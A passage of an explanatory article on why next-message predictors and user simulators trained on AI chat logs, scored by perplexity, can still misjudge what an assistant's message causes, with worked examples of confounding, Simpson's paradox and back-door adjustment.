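# Why accurately predicting a user's next message does not reveal what an AI's message causes

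## What does a next-message predictor learn, and what does its accuracy measure?

A next-message predictor is a language model that takes a conversation between a person and an AI assistant and gives probabilities for what the person will write next. Researchers build these models from logs of earlier conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT. A predictor can also be used as a user simulator, which stands in for a person by generating the user's messages turn after turn in a conversation with an assistant.

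Developers want next-message predictors because real users are slow and expensive to study, and because nobody can take back a bad reply to a real person. With a predictor, a team can try a new assistant on thousands of simulated users overnight. But the team needs to know how what people write or do would change if the assistant sent a different message. A predictor trained on logs gives the replies that usually came after such a message, so it can be very accurate about replies and still be wrong about the effect of changing the message.

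### The parts of a conversation

Most of what follows uses only five letters as notation, and they are close to those that *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) uses for experiments in which people talk to a chatbot. Suppose someone writes to an assistant, says that a landlord will not return a deposit, and asks what to do.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the deposit conversation |
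|---|---|---|
| H | The history: everything recorded before the assistant's message | The user's complaint and question |
| A | The assistant's message | A draft letter demanding the money |
| R | The user's reply | "Is there anything faster?" |
| U | What is true of the user but not recorded | The user is moving abroad in two weeks |
| Y | A later outcome | Whether the user has the money a month later |

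### Training on logs

UserLM, a pair of predictors from Microsoft Research, was trained in a typical way. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) started with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and kept 384,336 English ones after removing near-duplicates. They split the data by user, so nobody in the test data also appeared in training. They then "flipped" each conversation, training the model to predict the user's messages, rather than the assistant's, from everything before them. A special marker after the last assistant message trained the model to predict when users stop. The 343,951 training conversations gave 1,047,930 examples. Each example also included an "intent", a short summary of the user's goal that GPT-4o wrote from the whole conversation.

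The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower its log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token the user wrote, the loss on that token is log(1/p). With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss on a whole reply is the sum of the losses on its tokens, which equals −log P(R | H, A).

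This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the logs. Suppose 55 of every 100 logged users reply "yes" in a certain situation and 45 reply "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability p has an average loss of −0.55 log p − 0.45 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.55. Training therefore pushes the model towards the logged frequencies, and with enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions equal P(R | H, A). The loss does not depend on what the same users would have written after a different message.

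### What people use the predictors for

So far, these models have mainly been used to test assistants. In coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant when UserLM-8b, the larger of the two models, played the user, and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic because real users are vaguer and less cooperative than an assistant playing one. They also suggest using such models to estimate survey answers, judge assistants' replies and produce synthetic training data.

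Researchers also use simulators to train assistants. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had assistants converse with simulated users that rated each assistant message before replying, and used those ratings as the reward.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, in which the assistant drafts a message, predicts the user's reply, and revises the draft if the predicted reply is a complaint. On collaborative mathematics problems, final accuracy was 79.6% with this method and 74.1% with the same kind of reinforcement learning without the prediction.

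All of these uses involve comparing messages. An assistant that revises a draft because of a predicted complaint assumes the new draft will get a better reply than the old one would have. This is an assumption about the effect of changing the message, which the usual scores do not measure.

### How researchers score them

The standard score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On held-out WildChat conversations, UserLM-8b scored 4.33 with the intent and 5.60 without it. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, it scored 7.42 with the intent and 14.92 without it. Llama3-8b-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user, scored 21.40 on WildChat with the intent. The intent improves prediction partly because its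 author had read the whole conversation.

Newer models score lower. The largest simulator in the 2026 paper by Naous and colleagues has 27 billion parameters and scored 3.30 on its own WildChat test set, or 3.11 when it first wrote out a private evaluation of the assistant's message. A prompted assistant model of the same size scored 15.26. The difference between 3.30 and 4.33 does not measure progress, because the test conversations and tokens differ.

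For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models and privately note why they sent their messages and what they thought of the answers. The researchers then gave three leading models of the time (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) a conversation and asked for the single most likely next message. Another of the three models scored how closely the guess matched the real message in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 25 stands for a vague or incidental connection and 50 for a partial match. The average score was 21.6 with the conversation history alone. It rose to 30.6 with the users' private notes, on examples that a model had selected for having informative notes. Even then the guesses missed most of the next message, but many different replies are plausible at any point, and a single guess can match only one of them.

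Recent evaluations rely somewhat less on perplexity. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) score UserLM-2.0, the successor to UserLM, on whether a simulated user conveys the whole task and sounds like a person. By their combined standard, 46.2% of its conversations are valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Gul and colleagues gave the classifiers that grade naturalness only the user's turns, because differences in style between assistants revealed which conversations were simulated. This is a sensible fix, but it means that a reply can be graded as natural without fitting the message it answers.

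### Two predictions that look alike

A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that an assistant uses to choose a message given the history. For example, an assistant's policy might be to answer the deposit complaint with a draft letter four times in five and otherwise ask a question about the lease. The logging policy is the policy of the assistant that produced the recorded conversations.

The observational prediction, P(R | H, A), is how often reply R follows history H and message A in the logs. Suppose some logged users complained about a deposit and got the draft letter. If 30% of them then asked for something faster, the observational prediction for that reply is 30%.

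The interventional prediction, P(R | H, do(A)), gives the replies that would follow if the assistant sent A regardless of what else is true of the user. The word "do" means that someone set the message rather than observed it in the record. A product team could measure this by making the assistant send the letter to everyone with a deposit complaint and counting the requests for something faster. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places observational and interventional predictions on different rungs of a "ladder of causation".

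The effect of sending one message instead of another is the difference between what would follow each, for the same users and histories. If 30% of users would ask for something faster when sent the letter, and 20% would when sent the question about the lease, the effect of sending the letter instead of the question is ten percentage points. For a later outcome, Fresh and Shin write the effect of message a compared with message a′ as the average of Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′), where Y(H, a) is the outcome a user would have if a followed the history H.

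A confounder influences both the assistant's message and the user's response. Suppose the assistant remembers from earlier chats that the user is a lawyer, but the log omits that memory. The assistant cites the relevant statute, and the user replies with a sharp legal question. Someone reading the log might think the citation prompted the question, when the user's profession had more to do with it. Private thoughts like those in *ThoughtTrace* can include confounders, such as a goal the user had from the start, but a reaction to the assistant's message isn't one because it came too late to influence that message.

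The field's terminology can hide the distinction between prediction and causation. In their 2026 paper, Naous and colleagues write the probability of a conversation as a product of alternating terms for the user's and assistant's turns, and call this a "causal decomposition". Here "causal" means only that each turn's probability is conditioned on earlier turns, not later ones. The product describes the logged conversations correctly even when hidden facts about the users influence both sides' messages.

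### Only one reply exists

A user answers only the message that the assistant sent. For the person who got the draft letter, the log has a reply to the letter but none to the question about the lease. More logging does not supply the missing reply, because each new conversation also records only the reply to the message that was sent. Nobody can observe one person under two treatments at the same moment, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

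Zeng and colleagues' assistant may write several drafts before it shows one. To train its predictions, they needed a reply to every draft, but the user "replies only to the draft that is shown". After the conversation had ended, they asked the user what it would have replied to each discarded draft. This was possible because the user was a language model, Qwen3-32B. A person who has read the final version cannot react to the first draft as if they had not seen the final one. In a deployed product, a simulator would have to supply the missing replies, and any errors it made about the effects of drafts would carry over into the training.

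Test data, like training data, record only the user's reply to the message the assistant sent. Perplexity on held-out conversations and the similarity score in *ThoughtTrace* both compare a prediction with that reply, so neither can directly penalize a wrong prediction of how the user would have replied to a different message. Researchers can still compare groups of users who received different messages, but whether the comparison shows the messages' effect depends on why the users received them.

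### How accuracy can miss an effect

If an assistant picks its messages by coin toss, there is no confounding, and the observational and interventional predictions agree. Even then, a predictor's accuracy score barely depends on whether it has the effect of the message right.

A result from information theory gives the limit. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, studied how much a predictor gains from an extra piece of information, measured as the drop in the lowest average loss it can reach. For log loss the gain is the conditional mutual information. Applied to conversations:

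lowest loss knowing H − lowest loss knowing H and A = I(R; A | H)

The right-hand side measures how much information the assistant's message adds about the reply once the history is known. It is zero when the replies have the same distribution after every message, for a fixed history. It is also the most a predictor can gain by using the assistant's message.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant sends one of two messages after a certain conversation history, each half of the time. Users reply "yes" to one message 55% of the time and to the other 45%. That ten-point difference would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between the messages.

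| Predictor | "Yes" after message 1 | "Yes" after message 2 | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message | 50% | 50% | 0.6931 |
| Uses the message | 55% | 45% | 0.6881 |

Missing the effect completely adds 0.0050 nats to the predictor's loss, about 0.7% of the total. This increase shrinks roughly with the square of the effect, so missing a five-point effect would add about a quarter as much. It also shrinks when one message is rare. If the assistant sent message 1 in only 1% of cases, ignoring the difference would add about 0.0002 nats. If the logging policy always sent the same message after this history, ignoring the effect of switching would add nothing to the loss, however large that effect might be.

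Real replies are longer than one word, and most of the loss in predicting them comes from topic and wording. Suppose the "yes" or "no" opens a 30-token reply, and the predictor has UserLM-8b's perplexity of 4.33, which is about 1.47 nats per token, or 44 for the whole reply. Missing the effect adds 0.0050 nats, about one part in 8,800. That would raise the perplexity by less than 0.001, too little to show in a figure printed to two decimals. By contrast, giving UserLM-8b the user's intent reduced its loss by about 0.26 nats per token, some 1,500 times as much over a reply of this length. A predictor that ignored the assistant's message but predicted wording better by 0.001 nats per token would rank higher on the leaderboard.

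Scores based on a single best guess can be even less sensitive to a message's effect. If the shares of "yes" are instead 75% and 65%, the effect is still ten points, but "yes" is the best guess after either message, so a predictor that ignores the message is right exactly as often as one that uses it.

Training rewards a model for reading the assistant's message, because users refer to it, quote it and correct it, so the message as a whole often helps a lot in predicting the reply. But training gives almost no reward for learning a particular contrast, such as whether a softer refusal makes people more likely to accept it, and developers usually want to know about contrasts of that sort. A large model trained on enough examples may well learn the contrast anyway, since the loss is still lowest when the model gets it right. The average loss is a poor way to check whether it has, though. In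 1,000 conversations of the invented kind, about 275 of 500 users would say "yes" to one message and 225 of 500 to the other, a difference that is easy to see by comparing the two groups directly.

Evidence from surveys suggests that the gap also occurs in practice. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models simulate the answers of 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' average error on individual answers was 1.07 times that of two standard regression methods, but their error on the effects of the interventions was 2.10 times as large.

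Li and Ji then looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental data would. A prompt with examples from similar respondents gave the lowest error on answers for all three models, but it made the estimated effects worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. In one case, the error on the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A different prompt, which this test would not have consistently selected, improved the estimated effects in 8 of the 9. These were survey responses from models that are now well behind the frontier, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to chat logs. The problem with the method would still apply, because choosing a model by how well it reproduces responses can favor one that estimates effects less accurately.

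### Ignoring the message, or trusting the logs

A predictor can be wrong about effects because it hardly responds to the assistant's message. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, found an extreme form of this in general assistant models that had not been trained to simulate users. They had 11 models answer a question and then write the user's next turn. When the models wrote the most probable continuation, most of them almost never produced a real follow-up. They repeated the original question, carried on as the assistant or wrote out plans. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, but its rate of genuine follow-ups on them was near zero. More random sampling showed that some ability was present, raising the rate for a mid-sized model in the same family from 0% to 22%. Follow-ups on these problems also rose sharply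 when Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, so the assistant's text did have some influence on what the models wrote. Training on real user turns should help, and a developer can test for the problem by changing the assistant's message and checking whether the predicted reply changes sensibly.

A predictor can also respond to every detail of the assistant's message, match the logs perfectly, and still be wrong about what the message causes. If the logged assistant tended to send the draft letter to people who were already in a hurry, for reasons not recorded in the log, then requests for something faster will follow the letter more often than the letter causes them. A perfect predictor reproduces that pattern because it is trained to match P(R | H, A). A bigger model or a longer log of the same kind only brings its predictions closer to this inflated rate, and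 a held-out test from the same logs will give it a better score as a result.

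## How do conversation logs mix the user's situation with the assistant's influence?

In the deposit example, being in a hurry is a confounder only if it affects both which message a user gets and what the user replies. A habit of answering "ok thanks" to everything affects only the reply, so it does not make one message look better than another. The random sampling of a language model's words affects only the message, so it does not bias the comparison either.

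An assistant cannot react to information it never receives, so confounding requires that the assistant, or whoever chose it, had information missing from the log. In ordinary products, they can get such information in several ways.

### Context missing from the log

The oldest way this mixing happens is that a human responder reacts to something the log leaves out. A support agent on the phone hears that a caller is close to tears and speaks more gently, but the transcript records only the words. In transcripts like these, gentle messages tend to come before unhappy replies.

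AI assistants can also draw on information from outside the conversation. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things that can shape a reply. ChatGPT may show its sources under a reply, but the list can be incomplete and does not appear in shared links. People who open a shared link also cannot see the user's custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*.

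Some research datasets, such as *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), come from shared links. *ShareChat* contains 142,808 conversations, 102,740 of them with ChatGPT. Collection of the ChatGPT conversations ended in August 2025, before the current versions of the help pages, but anyone who collected shared links today would get conversations without the memories ChatGPT used, like the log that omitted the lawyer's profession.

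The hidden context can matter most for people in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. In OpenAI's tests on cases where risk builds up over several conversations, the updates that introduced these notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, responses were broadly comparable with and without the extra context. So the notes change ChatGPT's messages mainly for a small group of users, whose replies would probably differ from other people's even without the notes.

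Some evidence suggests that chatbots also respond differently to users with different psychological traits. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed four weeks of conversations between 110 people and a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. They grouped the users by questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. When users described distress with an outside cause, the estimated probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question was 27 percentage points lower for the high-risk group. On Replika, a companion app, the estimated probability was 26 points higher for high-risk users when they described inner distress, so the direction of any resulting bias could differ between products. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. Their method also reduced each user message to one of five categories, so part of the difference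 may come from details in the messages that an analyst with the full text could take into account.

### Who ends up with which assistant

Users also choose which assistant to use. In ShareChat, requests for information made up 63.3% of user messages on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Conversations averaged 1.41 turns on Perplexity and 5.28 on ChatGPT. Someone looking up a single fact has less reason to continue than someone drafting a report, whatever the answer looks like, so the shorter conversations don't show that Perplexity's style of answer makes people stop.

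An analyst can usually see the task in the transcript and adjust for it, but a user's tastes and circumstances are harder to see. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. In programming, the difficulty of a codebase can affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether its fix works. Differences in logged scores between assistants therefore partly reflect differences in their users and the problems those users bring.

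Sometimes the company chooses which model replies. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models for a single message, and that users would notice only if they asked. If such a router reacts only to the recorded conversation, the log contains the reason for the switch, even if it does not name the new model. If the router also uses notes from earlier conversations, the reason is missing too.

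People decide whether to share a conversation after seeing how it went, and Yan and colleagues expect them to favour conversations they find appropriate or valuable. This selection can distort a comparison even when no hidden factor influenced the assistant's messages.

### A comforting message that seems to backfire

Confounding can make a helpful message look harmful. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users whose recorded histories look alike, and half of them are distressed. The log doesn't record this, but the assistant has some evidence of it from saved memory. It sends a comforting message to 80% of the distressed users and 20% of the others, and everyone else gets a plain message. The developer wants to know whether comfort makes people more likely to continue the conversation. The comforting message adds ten percentage points in both groups, raising the rate from 30% to 40% among distressed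 users and from 80% to 90% among the others.

| Users | Message | Number | Number who continue | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | Comforting | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Distressed | Plain | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Not distressed | Comforting | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Not distressed | Plain | 400 | 320 | 80% |

An analyst who cannot see which users were distressed can only add up the rows for each message. Of the 500 users who got the comforting message, 160 + 90 = 250 continued, or 50%. Of the 500 who got the plain message, 30 + 320 = 350 continued, or 70%. The comforting message therefore appears to make users less likely to continue, by 20 percentage points.

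If the assistant comforted all 1,000 users, 40% of the distressed half and 90% of the other half would continue, for a total of 200 + 450 = 650 people, or 65%. If it sent them all the plain message, 150 + 400 = 550 would continue, or 55%. The true effect of comforting users is therefore an increase of 10 percentage points.

The logged result differs because the two messages went to different mixes of users. Distressed users made up 80% of those who got comfort and 20% of those who did not, a difference of 60 points. Their continuation rate is 50 points lower than other users', whichever message they get. The difference in mix therefore shifts the comparison by 0.6 × (−50) = −30 points, and the logged gap is 10 − 30 = −20 points. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

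A next-message predictor trained on enough of these conversations would reproduce the logged rates of 50% and 70%. A team that trusted the predictor might drop the comforting message, expecting continuation to rise from the current 60% to 70%, but it would fall to 55%.

### The back-door adjustment formula

The logged rates and the true ones average the same numbers with different weights. For users with history H, the rate in the log is

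P(R | H, A) = Σ_u P(R | H, A, U = u) × P(U = u | H, A)

and the rate if the assistant sent A to everyone is

P(R | H, do(A)) = Σ_u P(R | H, A, U = u) × P(U = u | H)

The symbol Σ_u means adding up over the values of U, here "distressed" and "not distressed". The two formulas differ only in the last term, which sets how much each kind of user counts. The formula for the log uses their share among people who got message A, which for the comforting message is 80% distressed and 20% not distressed. The formula with do(A) uses their share among all users with that history, which is 50% each. For the comforting message, it gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%.

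The formula with do(A) is called the back-door adjustment formula, after a type of path in diagrams where arrows run from causes to effects. Here, one arrow runs from the assistant's message to the user's reply. A second path, the "back door", runs backwards along the arrow from distress to the message and then forwards along the arrow from distress to the reply. Comparing only users with the same level of distress closes this path.

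The formula works only if U and H together cover everything that influences both the message and the reply. This condition is sequential ignorability, with U added to the recorded history. The formula also requires overlap, meaning that the assistant sometimes sends each message to each kind of user. If it comforted every distressed user, the log would not contain the continuation rate that the formula needs for distressed users who got the plain message. Finally, U must describe the user before the message. Comfort may work by improving the user's mood, so adjusting for mood after the message could remove part of the effect.

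*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) applies the same formula to medical treatment and stresses that data alone cannot confirm that the list of confounders is complete. For example, if researchers studying statins, which lower cholesterol, adjusted for age and other illnesses but not for patients' socioeconomic status, their estimate would be wrong and they could not detect the error from the data.

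### Counsellors on a crisis line

Researchers can sometimes correct for confounding without recording the confounder, as a study of crisis counselling shows. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied Crisis Text Line, where volunteer counsellors text with people in distress. They asked whether the service should give more conversations to counsellors with particular habits, such as using positive language or writing long messages. In the notation used here, A is what the counsellor writes, U is the unrecorded part of the texter's situation, and Y is the outcome.

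The study covered the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors and used two outcomes. The first was whether the texter rated the conversation as helpful. Texters rated only 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The second was whether the conversation came to a proper close, as 72% did, or ended because the texter stopped answering.

A simple comparison of good and bad conversations showed many differences. Counsellors used more positive language in conversations with good ratings. Conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages, compared with 20.0 for those that texters abandoned. A manager could easily conclude from these differences that they should favour upbeat counsellors who keep people talking.

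But counsellors choose their shifts, and texters differ by time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations at the morning peak and 22% in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who works at night may therefore have a better record without being better at the job. Zhang and colleagues divide the difference between two counsellors' records into the effect of their habits on the same texters and a remainder that comes from having different texters. The −20 points in the example divide in the same way, into +10 and −30.

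The 
platform's method of assigning conversations made it possible to remove that remainder. Counsellors pick their shifts, but within a shift the platform assigns conversations to them at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared counsellors only within the same shift, defined as the same six-hour block on the same day of the week in the same three-month period. They did not need to know how distressed each texter was, because random assignment gives counsellors on the same shift similar texters on average.

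Another bias would remain even if the service assigned conversations at random. Counsellors react to texters, so their behaviour partly reflects how the conversation is going. *Research explores hallmarks of effective conversations* (Lefkowitz, 2020) gives the example of "you're welcome". Counsellors who often write it may have better outcomes, but they are probably answering texters who have just thanked them. A counsellor who happens to get grateful texters will seem both more polite and more effective.

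To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues measured each counsellor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. A run of grateful texters in one half does not affect the other, but a counsellor's lasting habits show up in both. The method assumes that a counsellor's conversations do not influence one another, which is plausible because texters generally do not come back repeatedly and the service does not deliberately return them to the same counsellor.

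Counsellors whose conversations were longer had much higher rates of closure, but splitting the data greatly weakened this link, and comparing within shifts left it statistically insignificant. Much of the link was close to a tautology, because a conversation that the texter abandons is cut short by definition. The apparent benefit of positive language was largely due to circumstances, perhaps because it is easier to be upbeat with someone who is less distressed. Even after these corrections, counsellors who wrote longer messages or echoed the texter's words more closely tended to get better ratings.

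Even the links that remained were weak. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict, from two counsellors' habits in their first 40 conversations, which of them would do better on a shared shift in the next 40. It was right 56.6% of the time for ratings and 50.8% for closure, where guessing would give 50%. They then estimated that ratings would have been better in 74% of the 55 shifts they could examine if the quarter of counsellors the model ranked highest on each shift had taken all of that shift's conversations. They found no significant improvement in closure, although the raw correlations with closure had looked strong.

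These estimates treat assignment within a shift as random, which is not perfectly true, because the service gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thoughts and experienced counsellors can hold several conversations at once. The study also measures the effect of choosing a counsellor rather than a message. Long messages might be a sign of an eloquent counsellor, in which case telling everyone to write more would achieve little. For a developer of AI assistants, the nearest equivalent is choosing between whole assistants, so the method cannot show the effect of softening one sentence in one assistant's reply.

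### When nobody recorded the confounder

Zhang and colleagues did not need a record of distress because they knew how the service assigned its conversations. An analyst who has neither a record of the confounder nor a known assignment rule cannot use the log to separate the assistant's influence from the user's situation.

In the example of the comforting message, the log shows only that half of users got comfort, that 50% of them continued, and that 70% of the rest did. Another service would log the same figures if its assistant decided by coin toss whether to send comfort, and comfort itself cut continuation from 70% to 50%. A next-message predictor trained on either log would make the same predictions and get the same score, although comfort raises continuation by 10 points in the first service and lowers it by 20 in the second.

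The log rules out some possibilities. Of the 500 users who got comfort, 250 continued. If the other 500 had also got comfort, anywhere from none to all of them might have continued, so the rate with comfort for everyone is between 25% and 75%. By the same reasoning, the rate with the plain message for everyone is between 35% and 85%. The effect of comfort compared with the plain message is therefore between minus 60 and plus 40 percentage points, too wide a range to help anyone decide.

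Analysts often try to narrow the range by adjusting for what the log contains. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examined whether users write more richly after an assistant asks a curious question. The researchers paired each curious question with another question from the same model family on the same broad topic, choosing pairs that were similar in features such as how much the user had written and how many questions the user had asked. They then compared the users' next messages. They acknowledge that matching cannot remove confounding they did not observe. They also matched on the total length of the conversation, which is partly a result of what happened after the question. If curious questions keep people talking, matching on length could hide some of their effect.

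Adjusting for a stand-in may repair only part of the bias. Suppose the analyst of the comforting message uses a classifier that guesses from the text whether a user is distressed. Assume that it makes mistakes equally often in both groups, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with which message the user got or how the user responded. Applying the back-door formula to the classifier's label, instead of to distress itself, gives these results:

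| Accuracy of the distress label | Estimated effect of comfort |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | −20 points |
| 80% | −12 points |
| 90% | −4 points |
| 95% | +2 points |
| 100% | +10 points |

When the distress label is right nine times in ten, the estimated effect still has the wrong sign. These figures come from an example with strong confounding, and the error would be smaller if distress were less strongly linked to the assistant's choice. But an analyst without a direct record of distress usually cannot tell how strong that link is or how accurate the label is.

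Some statistical methods try to account for a hidden confounder by making assumptions about it. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) treats the population as a mixture of hidden types and models how type affects both action and outcome. Such methods need data rich enough to distinguish the types, but the three facts in the comfort log would fit many different mixtures. Simulated users are not an easy substitute, because *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a similar hidden difference between the groups in simulated experiments.

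Collecting new data can help when further analysis of the old data cannot. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with replays of each model on stored prompts, is enough to identify how well each model would do if everyone used it. The large log is not necessary, but it can make the estimates more precise. Their proof assumes a single exchange in which the user's hidden state can affect the model's output only through the recorded prompt. They note that this assumption generally fails in conversations with several rounds.

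## Does conditioning on the whole transcript solve the problem?

In the examples so far, the assistant had information about the user that was missing from the log, such as a saved memory. Many assistants have no such information. A language model with no memory, files or hidden instructions computes the probabilities of its next words from the text of the conversation, and a random number generator picks among them. A user's distress can therefore affect what the assistant writes only through what the user typed, which is in the log.

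Developers can make a good case that next-message predictors trained on complete transcripts correctly estimate what a message causes. Such a predictor is given all the information the assistant had, so the assistant's choice of message can't carry any extra information about the user. If this is right, confounding is a problem for crude comparisons of messages but not for these predictors.

The argument can hold even if hidden facts about users matter. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) considers health apps that prompt people to get moving. A person's mood lasts for a while and affects how they respond to a prompt, but the app doesn't measure it. Mood still causes no confounding if the app chooses its prompts using only what it has measured.

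### When the two predictions are equal

Let U stand for everything about the user that the log omits, and suppose the logging policy π depends only on the history. Then the probability of a message is the same for every kind of user with that history:

P(A | H, U = u) = π(A | H)

Bayes' rule gives the mix of users who received message A:

P(U = u | H, A) = P(U = u | H) × P(A | H, U = u) / P(A | H)

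Both P(A | H, U = u) and P(A | H) equal π(A | H), so they cancel:

P(U = u | H, A) = P(U = u | H)

The people who got message A after history H are therefore, on average, just like everyone else with history H. The formulas for the logged rate and the rate under do(A) differed only in which of these two mixes of users they used, so

P(R | H, A) = P(R | H, do(A))

for every message that the policy could send, meaning every message with π(A | H) above zero. Nobody has to know what U contains. The same steps work for a later outcome Y, as long as the assistant carries on after the message in the way it did in the logs.

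Without saved memory, for example, the assistant that comforted distressed users would have comforted the same share of both groups. The logged continuation rates would then have matched the true ones, 65% with comfort and 55% without. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an assistant like this, whose policy depends only on the earlier turns and the user's latest message.

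### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a puzzle to show what goes wrong when the condition fails. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not where the prize was beforehand. In the notation used here, U is the location of the prize, A is the choice of box, R is what the chosen box contains, and H is empty.

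A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. Those are perfect predictions about the expert. But suppose the model now imitates the expert and picks a box itself. It picks box 1 or box 2 with equal probability, and whichever it picks, it predicts a prize with certainty. Since the model has no idea where the prize is, the right answer is one half:

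P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × P(U = 1 | A = 1) + 0 × P(U = 2 | A = 1) = 1

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × P(U = 1) + 0 × P(U = 2) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence about the world. The model picked its box at random, so its choice doesn't provide the evidence that the expert's choice did.

Self-delusion can get worse when choices repeat. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator counts its own choices as evidence, each play of a machine multiplies by six (0.6/0.1) the odds that this machine is the best one rather than any particular other. A loss divides those odds by only three (0.75/0.25), so the imitator grows more confident in a machine even while it keeps losing. In two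 of three runs of 20 rounds, it settled on a wrong machine. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts found the best machine in all three.

A next-message predictor can make the same mistake about an assistant. Suppose the assistant in the logs remembered which users were lawyers and cited statutes mainly to them. If a developer then uses the predictor to test a statute citation from an assistant with no memory, it will still predict the kind of reply a lawyer would send.

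The problem goes away if the records include the location of the prize. The choice of box then adds no information about the location, so conditioning on the choice gives the same prediction as intervening on it. Ortega and colleagues add that in many tasks the observations contain enough information to reveal the hidden fact. If a long conversation about case law makes it obvious that the user is a lawyer, for example, a missing memory of the user's profession would do little harm.

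### Fresh and Shin's objection

The two predictions are equal if sequential ignorability holds. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) defines this to mean that each action is independent, given the history so far, of everything that would happen under every possible sequence of actions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which the action depends only on the recorded context and on randomness unrelated to anything else.

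Namkoong and colleagues think the condition almost always fails when researchers don't know the rule behind the recorded decisions. Doctors act on things they see at the bedside but never write down, and even automated systems in technology companies use information that nobody logs.

Fresh and Shin doubt that the condition holds in conversations with AI either. They point out that a person's traits shape what the person writes, which becomes part of the history that the AI responds to. The same traits also affect the outcome. They draw this as two chains of causes:

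U → R → H → A and U → Y

They conclude that the AI's message still depends on the user's traits after conditioning on the recorded history. Their Proposition 1 splits the difference in outcomes between people who got one message and people who got another into two parts: the effect of the message for a given history, and a bias from the two groups having different histories.

The proposition is correct, but the diagram does not support the conclusion about conditioning. Every path from U to A in these chains runs through H, so holding H fixed blocks it. Fresh and Shin describe a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll makes it worse, so the chatbot sends them different messages. But if the two had typed the same words, the chatbot would have had the same probabilities for its next message to each of them.

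The formal version of their argument has the same difficulty. For each message a, their bias formula compares two averages of the outcome that a would produce:

E[Y(H, a) | A = a, H] − E[Y(H, a) | H]

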